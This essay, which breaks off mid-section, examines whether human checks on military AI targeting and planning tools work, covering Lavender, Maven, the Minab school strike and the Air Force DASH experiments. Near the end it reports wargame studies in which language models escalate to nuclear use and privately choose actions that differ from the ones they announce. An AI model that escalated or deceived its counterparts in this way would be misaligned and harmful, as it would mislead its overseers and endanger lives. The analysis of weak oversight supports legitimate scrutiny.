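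Stated confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. People may not know what to do with a figure like 75 per cent, and In-Mind suggests using plain categories such as "low", "medium" and "high". These would be easier to read, but "high" might cover nominations that are 90 and 96 per cent likely to be right. Those two fall on opposite sides of the threshold if a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad.

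High stated confidence does the most damage when the machine is wrong, because it discourages the reviewer from checking. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Norwegian researchers scored past mammograms with two versions of the software used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. But both versions gave it to only about 45 per cent of the cancers that appeared between screenings. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the rest. Some of those tumours were probably not yet visible, but an enemy who had learned to disguise a launcher would be trying to cause this kind of error.

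Explanations have a more mixed record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 update, people given explanations improved more over working alone, but this does not show that they beat the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) split the 2024 experiments by whether people received feedback on the right answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (+0.30), though the margin of error includes zero.

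A plausible reading is that explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right, and that people learn to spot bad explanations only by finding out afterwards which ones were bad. Campagner and colleagues also cite researchers who warn that explanations can increase deference. The Israeli finding that added information made personnel as willing to follow the machine as to follow an analyst is consistent with either idea.

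Good advice can lead to worse decisions later, an effect that no yes-or-no formula includes. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which chess players who followed accurate advice on their next move then played worse, because the advice had led them into positions they did not understand. An officer who approves a good plan that she could not have devised might have the same trouble once the enemy responds.

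### Judging first

An officer who sees the machine's answer first may look only for evidence that supports it. Armies could require her to record her own judgement before the software shows its answer. Doing so would also produce the data needed to estimate *c* and *r*.

In all seven medical studies, participants gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. Radiologists who first gave a wrong answer about a knee mostly kept it. Answering first seems likely to have contributed, but the studies cannot show that it did because none had a comparison group that saw the machine's answer first.

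One solution is for somebody else to settle the disagreement. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. A high enough software score sent the case to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends deciding in advance when a physical experiment should settle a disagreement between researchers and AI. For a targeting staff, the equivalent might be another hour of drone footage. Either method takes time and staff, and the first officer has to complete the whole assessment herself before anyone can benefit from the machine's answer.

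### Planted errors and practice with feedback

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a laboratory version of baggage screening. Participants missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Many airports therefore insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and tell the screener afterwards. An army could plant false target nominations in the same way, provided that a reliable safeguard prevented them from leading to strikes.

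Evidence from baggage screening supports planting errors only indirectly, since a screener looks for weapons and an officer would be looking for mistakes by software. Planted errors could also backfire by making her suspicious of everything. Suppose the software is right 88 per cent of the time, and planted errors raise the share of mistakes she catches from 40 to 50 per cent but lower the share of right answers she accepts from 95 to 93 per cent. Joint accuracy then falls from 88.4 to 87.8 per cent. This might still be worthwhile if wrongful strikes are much worse than missed ones. A more serious worry is that she would learn to recognise the errors her own side thought to plant, but not others that the enemy may cause.

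Practice with feedback looks the most promising, though nobody has tested it properly. Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment in the 2024 analysis gave people about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand and no correct answers afterwards. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback. Human-machine combinations with feedback tended to do slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (+0.12), and those without it slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so it may have been more common in easier tasks. In three experiments with more detailed data, people learned to follow a better machine, but only when the cases contained some clue about when to do so.

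Seeing a machine fail may not be enough to change what people do. In one experiment reviewed by Fike and colleagues, people's stated trust fell after the AI made errors, but their reliance on it fell less. An instructor who wants to know whether officers have become more cautious should therefore look at their decisions, because what they say might be misleading. Researchers quoted in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) say that a brief training course is not enough, and that organisations should test people and software together when the software performs well, moderately and badly.

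Feedback helps people check a machine's answers only if it is accurate. A radiologist can compare her reading with a biopsy, but a targeting officer may have only a blurred image of a ruined house. If her army records every man killed in a strike as a fighter, she will come to believe that the software is never wrong, even when it misidentifies civilians. Exercises with known answers avoid this problem, but in them she learns how the software behaves against the enemy the designers imagined, which may differ from the real one.

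## Whether recommendations can be checked at the pace of war

An officer at war has to review machine recommendations quickly and may never learn which were right. Some critics of military AI doubt that her approval is worth much under those conditions. They argue that a reviewer's approval is only a formality if she has too little time, sees only what the software shows her, or cannot really refuse.

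A reviewer who approves every recommendation accepts all of the machine's right and wrong answers, so the two together are exactly as accurate as the machine alone. Her approval changes only who is blamed for the errors, and may make her a "moral crumple zone", someone held responsible for an automated system's failures despite having little control over it.

### Approval and control

Witnesses put this view to the US Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises the testimony as a warning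 that human approval "may not be enough to ensure manual control". Three of the five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, so critics of current practice were well represented.

People who favour military AI can hold part of this view too. Kahn (2025) thinks, in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, that putting a person in front of a machine gives "a false sense of security" and can even cause accidents. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a human correction makes a crash more likely. He is still responsible for the aircraft. Kahn expects armed forces to write rules that hold commanders and operators responsible for accidents with AI, as they already do when a ship runs aground.

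The Pentagon also answers its critics by pointing to human responsibility. Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official added that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. On this view, the commander exercises control before any single approval by setting thresholds, such as how much evidence a nomination needs and how many civilians a strike may endanger, and he answers for the results.

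A commander who requires two independent sources for every target may prevent more mistakes than a tired officer reading her three-hundredth file. But he can't set a sensible threshold for accepting the software's recommendations without knowing how often it is wrong about the targets he expects to meet. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, doubt that the Pentagon can tell him. Its January 2026 strategy calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. In May it raised the number of companies that may supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing staff and facilities.

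The commander also has to answer to investigators. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that those investigating a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. That is a good question, but it helps only if investigators can reconstruct what the software showed and what the officers could have checked.

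### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators could reconstruct a good deal about two cases in which American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft by mistake during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004:

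1. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without the crew noticing, so the aircraft did not answer the battery's radio query.
2. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad, because they covered such missiles from all over the world and not just the ones Iraq might have.
3. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder for the crew to compare their radar picture with anyone else's.
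4. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired to defend themselves.

The crew had finished their training, but it had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A person approved this engagement but had almost nothing except the computer's label to judge it by.

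According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the second shootdown involved even less human judgement. The Patriot's screen showed a missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready in case it was real. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had meant to order it to shoot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in January 2005. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic, and thought this suited a heavy missile attack. The war in Iraq was very different, because the Patriot engaged enemy ballistic missiles only nine times, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

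With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. If all 41,000 flights had come within range of a battery, there would have been 41 false alarms and nine real missiles, so more than four alarms in five would have been false. Many flights never came near a Patriot, so the actual share of false alarms would have been lower. But a crew trained for a heavy attack, in which nearly every alarm is real, would still expect too few false alarms here.

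### Lavender and the 20-second check

Patriot crews had a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming. In Gaza, by one account, Israeli officers spent even less time checking recommendations to target people who posed no immediate threat to them.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred, found about 10 per cent were mistakes, and then allowed wide use of the list.

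One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the officers, the main check was that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. The program mistakenly flagged police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A reviewer can't discover that a phone has changed hands in 20 seconds or by checking that its owner is a man.

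The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that something called Lavender existed, but disagree about whether it produced a list of people to attack. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the military has not published records that would show how long its analysts spent on each target. The 20-second figure may also describe only some officers in some weeks.

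Yahli Shereshevsky, an Israeli legal scholar, doubts the more general claim that officers become rubber stamps. He was one of the researchers behind the experiments in which Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when a machine recommended them. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that scholars repeat the claim so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He is right that it needs testing, though his experiments can't settle whether Abraham's sources described their work correctly.

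If the officers' figures are right, lack of staff does not explain such short checks. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, the review would take 37,000 hours, which 50 officers could finish in about three months. An army might reasonably decide that it cannot spare 50 trained officers for that long, or that targets will move in the meantime, but that is a commander's judgment about how much a check is worth.

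### How many of the people flagged are wrongly flagged

Mistakes accumulate quickly when software searches a large population for a small group. In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 people, 30,000 of whom belong to an armed group. The software flags 90 per cent of the members (its sensitivity) and leaves 99 per cent of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
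|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Everybody else | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

The software is wrong about only 1 per cent of the people outside the group, but 9,700 of the 36,700 people it flags are not members. That is about 26 mistakes in every hundred flagged names, where an officer who hears "99 per cent" might expect one.

The 10 per cent in Abraham's report is a different kind of figure because it is a share of the people on the list. If it is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were there by mistake. To limit mistakes to 10 per cent of its own list, the software in the example would have to correctly exclude about 99.7 per cent of non-members, and to limit them to 5 per cent, more than 99.8 per cent. Few tests could confirm such a figure, because the testers would have to know for certain who belongs to the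 group and who does not.

A human check could make up some of the difference if it brought in new information. Suppose that one in ten of the people wrongly flagged is a woman. A reviewer who checks only for sex removes those 970 names, and 24 per cent of the remaining list is still wrong. Suppose instead that the reviewer consults a source the software has not used, and rejects 60 per cent of the wrong names while keeping 95 per cent of the right ones. The share of wrong names falls by about half, to 13 per cent, but 3,880 people who do not belong on the list remain on it.

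A lawful strike depends on more than membership. The officer also needs to know where the person is, who else is there, and how much harm to those other people the attack would justify.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The US military used AI on a much larger scale when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. At US Central Command, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result.

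Military staffs had a good reason to want software that collects data. According to Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software does the collecting, analysts could in principle spend much more time on each target.

In Iran, much of the gain seems to have gone into hitting more targets. CSIS says more than 1,000 were hit in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

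Accounts conflict on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. Lyngaas's sources say that AI tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps people work with Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets. Maven's core functions predate its use of any language model, which supports this account. The accounts may differ partly in wording, because a model that summarises a thousand reports influences where an officer looks, even if it never proposes a target.

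CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives figures only for speed and staff numbers, not for mistakes. The public figures on accuracy are old, and the software has probably improved since then. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Even perfect object recognition would not have prevented the war's most notorious mistake, which was about what a building was used for.

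### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has investigated but not published its report. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and other outlets have repeated their account:

1. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall appeared between the two some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites.
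2. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. He or she recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.
3. The database still listed the school as a Guard facility. The entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*.
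4. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finish the target list. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.
5. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and relied on it too much, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

Counts of the dead vary. Defense One gave 175 in March. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gave at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Lyngaas, citing Iranian state media, gave 168 as the number of children killed. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, gives more than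 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. The lower totals come from later reports and may be more reliable, though none of these accounts explains the differences.

In a non-binding report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

### Whether AI was to blame

In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the compound was probably on a list that people had built over decades. They also said reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, but an out-of-date file gave them little reason for doubt. Software comparing old and new satellite images could have found the wall, and so could an internet search for the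 school. It is unclear whether anyone asked for an image comparison.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But if the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right, some users thought the software did spot such gaps. This would be automation bias caused by a missing alert, which none of the experiments on soldiers tested. According to Bloomberg's source, Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that earlier versions did not do this well enough.

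These accounts agree that the original error was human, but leave open whether the strike would have happened without Maven. A staff limited to about 100 targets on the first day might never have reached the school. But Guard naval sites were high on the list, so a smaller attack might still have included it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures. On the public evidence, this seems right, because a wrong database entry does no harm until somebody uses it, and Maven let the staff use far more entries in one day.

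Public reporting doesn't establish that software chose the school on its own. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that, in his opinion, a human had made the decision with help from AI. The public also doesn't know how Maven ranked the school, whether Claude processed anything about it, or how long the last reviewer spent on the file.

The approvals at Minab had little value as checks because they relied on the same record. Suppose four reviewers would each catch a wrong entry half the time. If they work from separate sources, an error gets past all four only one time in 16. If they all consult one database that lists a school as a "naval facility", an error that gets past the first reviewer will usually get past the rest, so the intelligence officer, the lawyer and the commander can each work carefully and still approve the strike.

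More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check other sources. The wall had stood for about ten years. If comparing old and new images takes an analyst an hour per target, which is a guess, the first day's list would have needed about 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 analysts. Moving targets would need a different check, but the list goes back decades, so analysts could have checked the buildings on it long before the war.

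The aftermath also tests the reply that commanders answer for their decisions. According to The Straits Times, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. EconoTimes reported that it was still unpublished in late October. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the bill would have little effect if the Pentagon never declared the report complete. Commanders may be answering for Minab in private, but outsiders can't tell whether they are, or what the next staff should do differently, until the findings are published.

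### When every target is lawful

The mistakes made by the Patriot crews and at Minab had identifiable causes, which better data and slower approval might have removed. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany worry more about what happens when the machine's recommendations are right.

Their argument starts with the laws of war, which forbid some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, and permit others, but never oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than they were allowed to, either from moral or political caution or because they could not find and process more. Software removes the limit on finding and processing targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human staff might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year, about 180 times as many.

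The law applies to each attack separately, prohibiting it if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If each attack on the longer list is likely to kill one civilian, and a careful lawyer would find every attack lawful, an army that attacks the whole list kills about 18,250 civilians in a year instead of 100, without any reviewer making a mistake. An officer who reviews one file at a time would still approve each strike, even with unlimited time and information, so only someone who decides how many attacks to make can limit the total number of deaths.

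Some evidence supports the claim that limited capacity used to hold armies back. According to Lyngaas, General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, said that the pace of operations in Afghanistan depended partly on how fast staffs could gather and analyse data. Data analysis and later AI then allowed many more strikes.

A longer list could also lead to more restraint. An army that knows of 18,250 lawful targets but has missiles for 1,000 can choose those farthest from people's homes, whereas an army that knows of only 100 may feel it has to attack them all. Whether a longer list leads to restraint probably depends on how many weapons the army has and what its leaders want. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this part of his work is theoretical. He also doesn't know whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, or would attack every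 target they could identify manually.

One remedy he and Shany discuss is a stricter rule for attacks that software helped to plan. The law could presume such an attack illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow civilian harm only when the target was of high value. A fixed number would be easier to enforce than a judgement about what is excessive. But states would have to agree on what makes a target valuable, and Shereshevsky points out that the rule could encourage the other side to hide its fighters among more civilians. The rule would also cover only attacks planned with software, so an army could escape it by claiming its officers had found the target themselves.

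## Whether machine advice on strategy can be trusted

Software now also gives advice on how many lawful targets to attack, in what order and to what end. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists American contracts for such software, including Thunderforge, which was awarded in March 2025. Under that contract, Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft supply language models that draft courses of action and help plan whole campaigns. The US commands for the Pacific and Europe are trying it out.

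When software nominates a person as a target, investigators can in principle find out whether that person was a fighter. Recommending a plan involves predicting what will happen if the army follows it and how much worse the alternatives would be. The army sees only the results of the plan it chose, so it can't directly check that comparison.

### Why a plan has no answer key

Suppose software recommends that an army cross a river in the north because the enemy is keeping its reserves in the south. The enemy sees the army bring up its bridging equipment and moves the reserves north, so acting on the recommendation has removed the reason for it. If the staff had rejected the plan, the reserves would have stayed in the south, and the officers might have concluded that they had turned down good advice.

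Even when a plan's outcome is known, it can mislead people about whether the plan was sound. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. He borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data usually helps to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct answer. Recognising an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, and working out what the enemy intends is a mystery.

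Calibrated trust also needs a track record, which builds up slowly in war. Suppose a good planning system's plans succeed 70 per cent of the time and a poor system's 50 per cent. An officer who thinks she is equally likely to have either system should be about 58 per cent sure that she has the good one after seeing a single plan succeed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, an armed force would need about 93 comparable operations with each system, and the enemy, the weapons and the software would all have changed long before the last of them. CSET notes that combat data is also too limited for the software to learn much about how wars turn out.

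Most plans are part puzzle and part mystery, and a good record on the puzzles is weak evidence about the mysteries.

### From reliability to fit

Pfaff proposes that commanders stop asking whether a model is reliable in isolation. They should ask whether the people and the software together suit the situation they are in, which he calls cognitive fit. It has three parts:

- Representational fit: the system detects the relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly.
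- Inferential fit: the people and the software arrive at plausible, coherent explanations that suit the context and can guide action.
- Adaptive fit: those explanations lead to timely decisions, and feedback leads the staff to revise its picture of the war.

The staff would assess all three in every planning cycle and watch for signs that its understanding was drifting away from events.

Representational fit is worth having, but it looks much like reliability, because a staff has always been able to check whether units are where the map shows them. Inferential fit is a more worrying test. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications, so a staff that judges a plan by its plausibility may be using the test that a bad plan is most likely to pass.

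Adaptive fit is the most useful of the three because it provides some of the repeated trials that strategy lacks. Before a plan starts, a staff could write down its assumptions and what would show each one to be wrong. For example, it could forecast that "the reserves will stay in the south for 48 hours" and mark that right or wrong two days later. A staff that plans air sorties every day could mark hundreds of these forecasts in a few months, even though it could never mark the campaign as a whole.

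Pfaff compares this kind of trust to a predator's, since a predator needs to catch only some of the animals it chases. However, a predator can try again after a failed hunt, while a government that takes bad advice on whether a nuclear-armed neighbour is bluffing may not get a second chance. His proposal therefore suits running a campaign better than deciding to start one.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

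The most detailed public figures on machine-made plans come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments begun in 2025. Software developers watch battle managers (the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight), build a tool in about two weeks, then test it against people working without it. In the first experiment, decisions took a seventh of the usual time on average, according to Air Force psychologist Elizabeth Frost in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*. The next two experiments produced fuller results.

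| | DASH-2, summer 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan for varied problems, such as protecting a drifting ship |
| People alone | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Workable plans, people | No figure | 48% |
| Workable plans, software | "On par" with people | 97% for the best tool |

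In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account of DASH-2, Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. She mentions one case in which 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid and a single adjustment would have raised the share above 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of 6,000 solutions were unworkable, finding those 1,800 by checking all 6,000 at a minute each would take 100 hours.

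Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious than the press release. He told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that uses a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud over the target. An officer could easily miss this error because the rest of the plan may be right. His remarks don't necessarily conflict with the official claim that the software was as accurate as people, since matching people would not have been hard if they did about as badly in DASH-2 as in DASH-3.

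The comparison of 97 and 48 per cent comes from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account of DASH-3. It favours the software in several ways, most of which Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, whose makers had reworked all the briefing material into a form it could use. The 48 per cent figure appears to cover the human teams in general. Most of them had trained for air operations and now had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and jamming. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of new documents, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training.

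Supporters of the software can fairly reply that war also gives tired people unfamiliar problems. Ohlund says that people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it. This advantage should carry over to a real headquarters. But he says that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

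The Air Force graded the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the graders, says how many plans they graded, or says whether they knew which ones came from software. Neither source gives a score for plans that people made with the software's help, although this is how officers would use it. "Viable and tactically valid" probably means that the aircraft can reach the target with a suitable weapon, and a bad plan can meet that standard.

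Public reports on later experiments have not filled these gaps. After a larger experiment in May 2026, Ohlund said the analysis was continuing and early trends resembled the previous results (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, on the event the Air Force announced that September, covers workload and teamwork but does not report what share of the plans were workable.

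### What can stand in for an answer key

Researchers have also tried substitutes for an answer key other than expert graders. COA-GPT drafts courses of action from excerpts of doctrine, and its developers scored the results in simulated battles. *MA-Bench* (2026) marks a model's plans against a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a citation to US joint planning doctrine, and scores critical omissions separately from harmful proposals. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes Swedish software that generates thousands of alternatives for a battalion during a battle and uses field manuals to estimate the outcome of each.

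All these methods are informative, but none can establish that a plan will work against a specific enemy in a coming battle. Software can win a simulated battle by exploiting flaws in the simulator, so a bad plan may pass. Checking a plan against doctrine may instead rule out a good one, because doctrine records what armies already believe. Eurisko's fleets would probably have failed such a check.

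A staff could learn more by testing a machine's plan both in simulation and against doctrine. A plan that wins the simulation but breaks with doctrine either exploits a loophole in the simulation or contains a new idea, so an experienced officer should look at it closely. A plan that passes both tests is competent and conventional, which is often good enough, though an enemy who has studied the same doctrine may expect it.

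### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations and found that most of the models escalated conflicts, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

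Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The games lasted 329 turns in all, and each turn went like this:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would do, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time.
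4. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more extreme one, to imitate an accident, and told only the side that had made it.

The models chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne placed the options on a numerical scale that the models could not see and recorded how far each model went. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

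| Share of sides that reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of the games, both sides reached at least the first level, which covers alerts and threats, so that figure is not a rate of nuclear use. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, after choosing slightly less extreme attacks. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

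GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that looks cautious in one test may be dangerous in another. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' stories.

The game itself may have encouraged some of the aggression. Every game produced a winner, and Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk and unpredictable. A model that plays such a leader aggressively is following its instructions, and it might give very different advice to a cautious general.

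### Asking a model for advice

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models in a role closer to that of an adviser. They asked eight models to recommend what a named country should do in 151 short scenarios, and repeated every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

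GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and the results look very different, partly because of how the researchers counted nuclear use. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, and Payne counted any side that launched at least one nuclear strike. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games. GPT-5.2's figure was 64 per cent, so the role, the opponent and the course of the crisis probably mattered as well.

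How much a model's answers vary may matter more to a commander than their average. When models were asked the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

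An officer who asks a model once gets one of several possible answers without knowing it. If she asks five times and gets both a blockade and a nuclear threat, she at least learns that the model's advice is inconsistent. Five matching answers would not show that the advice is sound. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Jensen and colleagues had no human experts answer the same questions, so nobody can tell whether people would have been more consistent. Several of the researchers work for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest because it supplies models for Thunderforge.

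### Whether a game predicts advice to a commander

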